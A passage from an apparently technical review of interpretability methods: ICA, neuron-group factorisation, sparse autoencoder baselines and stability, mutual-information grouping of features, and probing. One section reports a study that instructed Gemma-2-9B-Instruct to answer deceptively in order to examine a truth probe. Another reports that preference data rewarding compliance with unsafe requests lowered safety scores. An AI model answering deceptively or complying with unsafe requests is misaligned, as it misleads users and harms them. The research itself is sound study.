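They then ran two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. In sparse probing, a classifier recognises a category of text from the few components or SAE entries that best distinguish it. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, the components were competitive with public SAEs and better than principal components. On one Gemma layer, they also beat SAEs with small dictionaries, so having fewer directions to choose from does not fully explain their advantage.

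The second test, targeted perturbation, removes the entries most associated with one category and checks whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for the others. The components did better than SAEs when Liu and Han removed a small or moderate number of entries. With larger numbers, the SAEs did as well and sometimes better. This is partly because 100 entries are about 4% of a full set of components for Gemma but only 0.6% of an SAE dictionary of 16,384. Liu and Han also cite a warning that this test is sensitive to its settings, so relying on it alone would be unwise.

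The two methods find overlapping but different directions. Liu and Han compared each component with the closest SAE direction in the same layer, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among the Gemma components they sampled, the cosine ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, with a median of 0.43. The closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09, so the median is far above chance, but the worst-matched component matches no better than chance. In an example sentence, SAE entries mostly peaked at single words, while the independent components often stayed active over a longer stretch, such as the one containing "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash".

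Liu and Han also labelled 150 randomly chosen components by hand. They found a usable label for 142 and were highly confident in 127. A second expert tested those 127 labels on new sentences, fully supporting 121 and partly supporting the other six. This is good evidence that people can interpret the components, but Liu and Han didn't repeat the procedure with SAE entries or random directions, so the results don't show whether the components are easier to interpret than either.

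Like ICA in general, the method is limited by superposition. It also finds only single directions. A natural next step would be to group the components by the dependence that remains between them, as in independent subspace analysis.

### Features built from groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, start from neurons that fire together. They work inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position in the text separately. They record its neurons' activations on n tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

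A ≈ ZY

Each of the k columns of Z is a feature, which assigns a weight to every neuron. The matrix Y gives the strength of each feature on each token. It has no negative entries, so features can be added together but never subtracted. The algorithm updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the error, and keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z. Each feature is then a weighted group of neurons, and a neuron can belong to several groups. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because only one of the two factors, Y, has to be nonnegative.

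Shafran and colleagues compared 100 of these features per layer with SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In the first test, a language model described each feature and wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. They did about as well as public SAEs and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data.

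In the second test, the researchers amplified a feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that". Another model rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The factorised features beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled sentences. But the scores were low. Each rating could be as high as 2, and the combined scores for Llama averaged between about 0.1 and 0.45, depending on the layer.

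An experiment with GPT-2 Large shows why it helps to let groups overlap. The features for the seven days shared a core set of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. Most other days followed the same pattern, with small exceptions such as Thursday's neurons, which also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6. If each neuron could belong to only one group, the core would have to join one day's group or form a separate one, and the seven complete features would disappear.

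These results are more encouraging for co-activation than the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, in which groups selected by activation alone did no better than shuffled ones. But the tests differ, because amplifying a group shows which behaviours it can cause, while ablating it shows which behaviours normally depend on it. Shafran and colleagues also tested fewer than 500 features per layer, and it is unclear whether the factorisation would work with the tens of thousands that an SAE provides.

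### Grouping positions in text

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with clusters of tokens. They grouped 780,000 tokens, each in its context, by how parts of the language model Pythia-14M contribute to predicting them. This corresponds to grouping the rows instead of the columns in the earlier table, which has one row per input and one column per neuron.

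The measure is called susceptibility. Gordon and colleagues sampled many slightly altered versions of the model's weights, favouring versions that still predict text well. For a component C, such as an attention head, and a token y in context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

Here ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, L is the average loss over all text, and φ_C is the change in average loss from altering C alone. A negative value means that when altering C harms the model overall, it also tends to make this token less likely, which suggests that C helps to predict the token. With 32 components, each token gets 32 numbers. The clustering algorithm links tokens with similar numbers and looks for groups with only weak links to tokens outside them.

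It found 510 clusters, which often reflect a token's role as well as its identity. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark emphasis fall in different clusters. "Will", "must" and "should" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Gordon and colleagues then looked for matching features in SAEs for the larger Pythia-70M, since none were available for Pythia-14M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the cluster's tokens, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of sampled cases. They found a match for 259 clusters, or 51%. Almost all the matching features were unusually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

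This suggests that the two methods detect some of the same patterns. But many clusters consist of a single token in a particular context, which SAE features often capture too, so some matches may have been easy to get. Clusters based only on token identity would have been a useful control. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because each token belongs to one cluster but can activate many SAE features.

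The method found fewer clusters in larger models, perhaps because susceptibilities are harder to estimate in them. It found between 241 and 358 in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It also does not find modules directly. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes the broader aim as finding components that respond to changes in the data together, much as biologists group genes that are active together. To find those components, researchers would have to group the columns.

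### Do SAEs beat simple baselines?

Much recent criticism of SAEs concerns how they compare with simpler baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help to build probes, the classifiers that read a chosen property from activations. For each of 113 datasets, they used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary methods, then picked again with SAE-based probes included. They chose an SAE-based probe for 14 datasets, but including these probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. It also gave no consistent gain when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

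This is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a property that already has labels, but weaker evidence against using them for their main purpose, which is to find properties that nobody has thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may be useful for other tasks and cite earlier work that used them to remove bias from a classifier.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features by making artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the underlying features.

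They also trained SAEs on real language models while restricting some weights to random values. The restricted versions scored about as well as ordinary SAEs on how interpretable their entries were (0.87 against 0.90), on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

These comparisons are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear. Most of the results close to those of ordinary SAEs come from a version whose decoder directions could move as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, which is higher than most of the ICA components had with their nearest SAE entry. With fixed random directions, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score was about 0.6. In sparse probing, however, fixed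 random directions matched ordinary SAEs at one sparsity setting. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

Single neurons are another baseline. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many features in transcoders, which are sparse replacements for an MLP layer, are "neurons in disguise". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends comparing any new dictionary method with neurons. It also calls for better ways to cluster neurons, because even sparse circuits contain too many for a person to interpret easily.

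Grouping methods need baselines too. On the GPT-2 circuits, NDM did far better than a random rotation, but the weight-based groups in *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* did hardly better than random ones. SAEs and grouping can both miss rare features, because a rare feature contributes little to an SAE's reconstruction error and a rarely active neuron has little entropy to share. Normalising MI helps with rarely active neurons, but not with a rare feature spread over many frequently active ones.

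### Features that vary between training runs

Training an SAE twice on the same data can produce different dictionaries, which should not happen if SAEs find the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed just the random starting weights of an SAE with about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

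One reply is that better training can reduce the problem. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistency, reports a mean correlation of 0.80 between the dictionaries of separate TopK runs with suitable design choices. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the features that vary matter less. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

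They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended on the type of SAE:

| Type | Typical active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a charge for activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

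Removing unstable features from the TopK SAEs did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. About 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores for how well descriptions fitted their features, but few of those features were stable. Checking stability can therefore reveal a failure that interpretability scores miss. Plausible descriptions are weak evidence for groups of neurons too, including the modules that ULCMOD found in Qwen models.

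Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different choices of direction within the same subspace. They demonstrated this using 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Separate SAEs reliably found the other 80. A feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly reproducible.

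This would favour methods that look for subspaces, since a subspace could be reproducible even if the directions within it are not. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the artificial example, because the unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A subspace that large is far from the small, separate subspaces that NDM aims for, and finding it twice is much less informative than finding the same plane twice.

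Grouping neurons avoids one source of variation because there is no second model to train. Hierarchical clustering gives the same groups every time from the same MI table. But Louvain can give different groups on each run, NDM can get stuck, and choices such as the threshold or the number of groups can change the result of any method. Shafran and colleagues found that three ways of starting their factorisation gave similar average scores, but the groups may still have contained different neurons. A fairer test would match groups across runs and count how many reappear, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for SAE features.

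## Grouping dictionary features that fire together

An SAE can split one variable into many entries, and its list of entries doesn't show which ones belong together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues explain how this happens when a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle. Two entries could rebuild the circle, but both would have to be active on almost every mention of a day. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large SAE tends to learn many entries spread around the circle, each active near one part of it.

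The Monday entry alone does not show that Monday is one point in a cycle. Other variables, such as years, divide less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B represent a year with some entries that fire for its last digit and others that indicate its decade. They suggest that splitting a variable across entries also explains why amplifying a single entry often fails to steer a model, since this pushes the activation off the curve on which the variable's values lie.

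### Mutual information between entries

In June 2026, a group also led by Bhalla applied MI to this problem. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trained an SAE with about 65,000 entries on a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They treated each entry as an on/off variable that is on for a sample of text if the entry fired there. For every pair of entries g and h, they calculated

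normalised MI = I(g;h) / √(H(g) H(h))

where the denominator is the geometric mean of the two entropies. They kept the top 1% of pairs as weighted links, ran the Leiden algorithm, and dropped groups with fewer than four entries. This left 814 groups.

Suppose two entries each fire on 1% of samples and fire together on 0.5%. Each has an entropy of 0.081 bits, and they share 0.025 bits. The on/off neurons A and B from the earlier table, which agree on 80% of inputs, share 0.28 bits, about 11 times as much. But dividing the shared information by the geometric mean of the two entropies gives 0.32 for the rare pair and 0.28 for A and B.

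The geometric mean also helps when an SAE has both a broad entry and a narrow one. If one entry fires on 1% of samples and another fires on a tenth of those samples, their score is 0.22, whereas dividing by the larger entropy would give 0.08.

Very rare entries remain a problem because normalising can exaggerate a coincidence. If two entries each fire on 2 samples out of a million and fire together once, their score is 0.43, higher than in either example above. A given pair has only a 4 in a million chance of doing this by coincidence, but 10,000 entries this rare would form 50 million pairs, so about 200 pairs would do it. Requiring a minimum number of firings would prevent most of these spurious scores. A second method in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, which doesn't use MI, keeps only entries that appear in at least 200 examples.

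The number of pairs is also a practical problem. An SAE with 65,536 entries has 2.1 billion pairs, so computing the scores at a millisecond each would take 25 days. Treating entries as on or off makes this much faster, because the MI then depends only on how often each entry fires and how often both fire together, and a matrix multiplication gives all the joint counts. Storing the scores takes 8.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Keeping only the top 1% still leaves 21 million links, an average of 655 per entry.

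With this shortcut, the score ignores how strongly an entry fires, which can carry meaning. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom described an example from Gemma-2-2b. One entry fires on "some of" and another on "all of", and both fire on phrases in between. The "some of" entry fires more strongly on "many of", and the "all of" entry fires more strongly on "almost all of". An on/off score can link the two entries, but it can't show that they form a scale.

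### Using the groups to audit training data

*Anatomy of Post-Training* used the 814 groups to predict what a model would learn from a dataset. In preference training, a model sees pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and becomes more likely to write responses like the chosen one. The researchers took about 260,000 such pairs from the public dataset Dolci and sorted most of them into 512 clusters by which groups were active in either response. Within each cluster, they measured whether a group's entries fired in more of the chosen responses than the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset. They then ranked these effects, by default including only those with the same sign in both halves of the data.

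They then trained the model on Dolci and compared its responses before and after. The predicted changes in the groups' activity explained about 90% of the variance in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). They also used the groups to find examples in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. As they expected, the model scored lower on a safety test after training.

This is good evidence that the groups are useful for summarising a dataset, but weaker evidence that they are the right groups. Averaging over many entries reduces noise however they are chosen, so random groups might also predict the changes well. The second method, which groups entries with k-means, had a lower R² of 0.58, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the k-means method predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, which often make up only about 0.1% of the data. A fairer test would be to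 make the same predictions with MI groups, k-means groups and random groups of the same sizes.

### Entries that never fire together

The days of the week are a hard case for any method that groups entries that fire together. A token can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday", so entries for the two days rarely fire on the same token, even though they represent values of one variable.

In principle, MI can detect this, because it counts exclusion as a kind of dependence. For rare entries, however, the dependence is tiny. If two unrelated entries each fire on 1% of samples, they fire together on only one sample in 10,000, so never firing together is hardly surprising. The table compares four pairs of entries on several scores:

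| Pair | Normalised MI | Jaccard | Phi | Ising coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each on 50% of samples, agreeing on 80% | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Each on 1%, both on 0.5% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.32 |
| Each on 1%, unrelated | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Each on 1%, never together | 0.002 | 0 | −0.01 | −∞ |

The Jaccard score is the number of samples on which both entries fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. It ranks the exclusive pair below the unrelated one. Phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient for on/off variables, hardly distinguishes the two. Normalised MI correctly ranks the exclusive pair above the unrelated one, but scores it about 175 times lower than the pair that often fires together. Even if every sample contained exactly one day of the week, the entries for two different days would have a normalised MI of only 0.06.

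Small samples make the problem worse. Two unrelated entries that each fire 1% of the time have a 37% chance of never firing together in 10,000 samples. If they never did, they would be indistinguishable in the data from a pair that truly cannot fire together.

The result also depends on what counts as a sample. Monday and Tuesday appear together in a timetable or a diary, so if each sample is a longer passage, their entries may look like the second row of the table, and the MI recipe could group the days after all. But longer samples also link entries that only share a topic, like the ski and snow detectors discussed earlier.

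Bhalla, Fel and colleagues address exclusion more directly with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if entry i is active and −1 if it isn't, and model the probability of each pattern of activity as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between two entries once the model has allowed for all the others. If A and B fire together only because both tend to fire with C, their coupling should be close to zero. For two entries on their own, the coupling is a quarter of the natural logarithm of p(both) p(neither) / (p(only i) p(only j)), which gives the last column of the table. A penalty on large couplings keeps the exclusive pair's value finite. The researchers then run the Louvain algorithm on the absolute values,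 so strong exclusion links two entries just as firing together does.

Exclusion alone can't define a variable, though, because an entry for "Monday" also excludes an entry for "cat". A group of all the words that exclude one another would have thousands of members and would not show that seven of them are days. In one sense "Monday" and "cat" belong together, since both are values of the variable "current token", and neighbour distance minimisation assumes that such features share a subspace.

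In an artificial test with 48 known shapes, such as circles and spheres, the couplings separated the entries for different shapes most clearly when the SAE used about 8 to 16 active entries. Different shapes shared entries when fewer were active, and each shape broke into several groups when more were active. In an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which the researchers already knew about, and a new group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They still call this kind of grouping "possible but unreliable", because many entries respond to more than one variable.

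### Entries that point in similar directions

Engels and colleagues avoided the problem of exclusion by comparing the cosines between entries' directions, ignoring when the entries fire. If seven entries, one for each day of the week, are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62, while directions two steps apart have a cosine of −0.22. A threshold of 0.5 therefore links each day only to the day before and the day after, but together these links connect all seven.

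For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 entries into 1,000 clusters. They inspected roughly half of the clusters and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. For Mistral 7B, spectral clustering did not work well on all 65,536 entries at once, so they linked each entry to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and took each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 and found the days and months again, but no other clear examples. They couldn't tell whether such variables are rare, whether the clustering missed them, or whether most have too many dimensions to recognise in a plot.

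Engels and colleagues used MI differently, to test clusters they had already formed. They projected each cluster's activity onto a plane, rotated the axes through 1,000 angles, and estimated the MI between the two coordinates at each angle. If the MI is close to zero at some angle, the plane contains two independent variables, such as latitude and longitude. If it is high at every angle, the two dimensions can't be separated into independent variables. A second test checked whether many points lie close to a single line, which would suggest two features that rarely occur together. Of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on a combination of the two tests, so a researcher could have used the tests to find the circles without looking at every plot.

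The researchers also tested whether Mistral uses the plane that clustering found. They gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which it answered 31 correctly. At the token for the day, they moved the activation to another day's position in the plane and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. They then subtracted the model's score for the answer that fitted the new day from its score for the original answer. The difference averaged −2.01, so the model now scored the new answer higher on average. A plane found using labelled examples did slightly better, at −2.58. But when they applied the same planes two layers earlier, the one from clustering still gave −2.32, while the labelled one gave 0.03.

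This is more direct evidence of function than the predictions about Dolci, although it concerns only one cluster. GPT-2 also has a circle for the days, but it answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so a clear geometric group doesn't guarantee that the model can use it for the task a researcher has in mind.

### Co-occurrence at different scales

Clarke and colleagues counted how often dictionary entries fire on the same token and linked pairs with high Jaccard scores. They raised the threshold until no connected group had more than 200 entries. Most entries were not grouped with any other, and many pairs fired together less often than they would by chance. In GPT-2, the groups also became smaller as the dictionary grew from 768 to 49,152 entries. Finer entries are less likely to fire together, so this method may work least well on large dictionaries, where grouping is most needed.

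Surprisingly, the method still found the days of the week. One group in GPT-2's first layer has an entry for each day and an eighth entry that fires alongside them when the token has no space before it ("Monday" instead of " Monday"). The day entries don't fire with each other, but the method grouped them because each fires with the eighth entry. Without that entry, it would probably have left the days separate. Viewed alone, the eighth entry looks like a second entry for Tuesday, and its role is clear only when it is seen with the rest of the group.

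In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for much larger groups. They took about 16,000 dictionary features from one layer of Gemma-2-2b and counted two as occurring together if both fired within the same 256 tokens. Spectral clustering into two groups separated features for code and mathematics from those for ordinary English. With three groups, the English features split into one group for dialogue and short messages and another mainly for scientific papers. The researchers call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

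They also tested whether entries in the same lobe point in similar directions. Clusters based on co-occurrence agreed with clusters based on direction more than shuffled clusters did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted an entry's lobe from its direction beat the same test on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how close the agreement is, because with thousands of entries even modest agreement can be many standard deviations above chance.

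### Whether the scores agree

At this coarse scale, grouping entries that fire together and grouping entries that point in similar directions give related groups, but the two methods can differ on individual variables. Clarke and colleagues found a group in Gemma-2-2b for the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". They also trained a probe to find the direction that represents number words, and the entry for "one" matched that direction most closely. That entry was missing from the group because it rarely fires with the others, and a method based on direction might well have included it.

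Bhalla, Fel and colleagues compared five scores on three known variables (colours, days and temperature). They used labels to pick three entries for each variable, then checked whether each score was high between entries for the same variable and low between entries for different variables. Ising couplings and the conditional probability of firing together separated the variables best. The cosine between directions and the correlation between activation strengths failed. Pointwise MI, which compares how often two entries fire together with how often chance predicts, was not among the two best. This result is only weak evidence about the normalised MI in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, because pointwise MI covers only the cases where both entries fire, while normalised MI averages over all four combinations of firing and not firing.

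The failure of cosine can be consistent with the circles that Engels and colleagues found. Three of the seven days need not be neighbours on the circle, and days that aren't neighbours can point in quite different directions. Cosine can therefore group all seven days by linking neighbours, and still fail when given only three of them. The comparison also has only nine entries.

Li, Michaud and colleagues tried five co-occurrence scores, including Jaccard and phi, and found that phi agreed best with the directions of the entries. This is a reason to prefer phi only if direction reliably indicates which entries belong together, and the nine-entry comparison suggests that it often doesn't.

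A fourth approach compares the contexts in which entries fire. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, built a graph for each of 2,048 GPT-2 entries. The nodes are tokens that often appear near strong activations, and links connect tokens that occur close together. They grouped entries whose graphs have similar structure, even if their tokens differ. They also labelled each entry by its main type of token, such as letters or punctuation. On average, 76.0% of the entries in a cluster had the cluster's most common label, compared with 75.4% for clusters based on direction and 85.4% for clusters based on which tokens appear.

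The graphs produced clusters dominated by alphabetic tokens, which the direction-based clustering did not. The direction-based clusters all seem to have had punctuation and other symbols as their most common label. If so, their score of 75.4% is the share of entries with that label, and putting every entry in a single cluster would have scored the same. The graphs scored less than one percentage point higher, in a small test on artificial text.

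Groups may also be easier to reproduce than single entries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on the same layer and found that individual entries matched poorly. For a known variable, however, the SAEs' patterns of activity across its values were very similar, even though the SAEs had divided the variable into different entries. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable entries can be different choices of direction within one subspace. But the SAE comparison used prompts designed to vary one known quantity at a time, so it doesn't show whether unsupervised groups are equally stable. Running the MI recipe on several SAEs and matching the resulting groups would test this.

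## Probes and supervised subspaces compared

Grouping and dictionary learning both produce parts that someone then has to name. Probing starts with a named property, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, and a set of inputs labelled for that property. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector, training sets W and b, and g turns the result into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single direction in activation space, and the prediction depends on how far an activation lies along it.

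A sparse probe can use only a few neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to at most k neurons. Trying every set of k neurons quickly becomes impractical, so researchers often rank neurons one at a time, for example by their mutual information (MI) with the label. Gurnee and colleagues added an algorithm that finds the best possible set when k is small. Like pairwise grouping, ranking can miss a property that is the exclusive-or of two neurons. (A linear probe that receives both neurons fails too, because no weighted sum of them separates the two answers.)

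Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seem dedicated to broad properties, such as whether a text is Python code. In the early layers, compound words such as "social security" depended on combinations of polysemantic neurons. They also warn that the result depends on which inputs are used as negative examples. A probe for politicians' names may find a neuron for people in general if the negative examples are random words, or a neuron for anything political if they are other people's names.

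### From a probe's loss to mutual information

A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the MI between the activations and the label:

I(T;h) ≥ H(T) − L

Here T is the label and L is the probe's average loss on new inputs, in bits. The 2021 thread's proposal relies on the same bound, but the bound is easier to use with labels because a researcher can calculate H(T) from the label frequencies.

Suppose half of the inputs have a property, so H(T) is 1 bit, and two probes are each right 90% of the time. The first always gives its answer a probability of 90%. Its loss is 0.47 bits, so the activations contain at least 0.53 bits about the property. The second gives the right answer a probability of 100% on 80% of the inputs and gives both answers 50% on the rest. Its loss is 0.2 bits, which raises the bound to 0.8 bits. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, and *Understanding Probe Behaviors through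 Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) concludes that loss has a better theoretical basis than accuracy.

Better probes give tighter bounds, so Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that anyone measuring information should use the best probe available, however complex. But they also show why this measurement reveals little about the network. Processing can't add information, so the activations of the language model BERT contain no more information about a word's grammatical role than the sentence does. They contain just as much if every sentence produces different activations. A sufficiently powerful probe could work out the grammar by itself.

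Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a control that keeps each word's identity but discards its context. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher information estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%. Much of the information a probe finds in BERT about these properties is therefore available from the identity of the words alone.

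A linear probe measures only how much of the information a weighted sum can recover. This is often more relevant, because a transformer's later layers also read the residual stream through weighted sums. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that any feature a transformer reads this way must occupy the same subspace in every context. Their definition covers only features that a linear map can recover, so they have already assumed much of their conclusion.

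In a more informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and linear probes succeeded. So a linear probe can fail to find information that the network uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also warns against concluding too much from a failed probe.

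### Naming before or after

A probe shows where in a network a researcher can read a property, such as the layer from which it becomes readable. Unlike grouping neurons, it doesn't divide the rest of the layer into parts.

The need for a named property also limits what probing can discover. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that this need restricts researchers to existing labelled datasets, often in English, and to properties they already expect to matter. This is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for something nobody anticipated, such as the subgraph for social reasoning in Olah's example.

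However, labels are a large advantage when the property is known. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and measured how strongly the best SAE feature or probe correlated with each concept. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, probes did substantially better than every type of SAE until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9.

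A researcher could also combine the methods by grouping neurons first, then training the same probe on each group to see which groups contain information about a known property. This would label some groups and leave fewer to investigate by other means.

### Information that the network does not use

The standard objection to probing is that a network may not use the information a probe can read from its activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing. Belinkov's review describes a direct test by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which a property never varied, so learning it could not help with the task. Probes could still sometimes predict the property from the activations.

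Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in either direction. They trained a vision transformer, which keeps a vector for each image patch, to count one to ten objects in an image. In the last layers, linear probes could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the vector for a patch containing an object, but replacing that vector with the corresponding one from an image with a different count had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on these vectors, yet replacing one of them could change the answer from 1 to 2.

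The summary vector showed a similar delay. Probes read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last ones. This is partly expected, because the network makes its final prediction from the summary vector and no longer needs the patches. But this is also how leftover information arises, and a probe alone would not show that the information is left over.

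Belinkov describes one response to the objection, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which assign a random label to each word. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is more meaningful than its accuracy alone. Linear probes tend to have a large gap, and nonlinear probes a small one. A large gap helps to rule out that the probe has learned the task by itself, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information.

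Concept erasure tests more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it used from the activations, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer predict the property. They then measured how much worse the language model became. Removing a property that was easy to probe did not always hurt the model much. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to subjects. So probes find some information that a model uses and some that it doesn't, and only an intervention can distinguish the two.

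In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the model. They ranked the entries of an SAE by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each entry. The two top-100 lists had 12 entries in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

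Removing the entries on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random entries changed 1%. Ranking the entries on half of the statements and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap to 12% for the shared entries against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Part of the gap is expected, because the shared entries were chosen for their estimated effect on the answer.

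Part of the mismatch arose because the first ranking ignored how active each entry is. An entry that points in the probe's direction contributes nothing if it never fires. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose the 16 entries that contributed most to the probe's output, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned entries. A probe can therefore be a reasonable guide to what the model uses, if researchers look beyond the probe's weights. The match also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that directions for relations between broader and narrower concepts predicted labels well and influenced outputs in two Llama models, while in Qwen3 14B they often predicted labels but had little influence.

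Grouping by activation statistics faces the same objection. In the last layers of Huang and Chang's counting network, a patch from which a probe can read the count with 90% accuracy must contain at least 2.5 of the count's 3.3 bits. Any two such patches therefore share at least 1.7 bits. A clustering algorithm that used MI would probably group them, although the network no longer uses either one. Grouping may be more vulnerable to this objection than probing, because a probe at least targets a property that someone thinks is relevant to the task. As with probes, the remedy is to intervene on the group and measure what changes.

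### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues combined supervised training with this kind of test. They applied a linear map Q to the activation vector and divided the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

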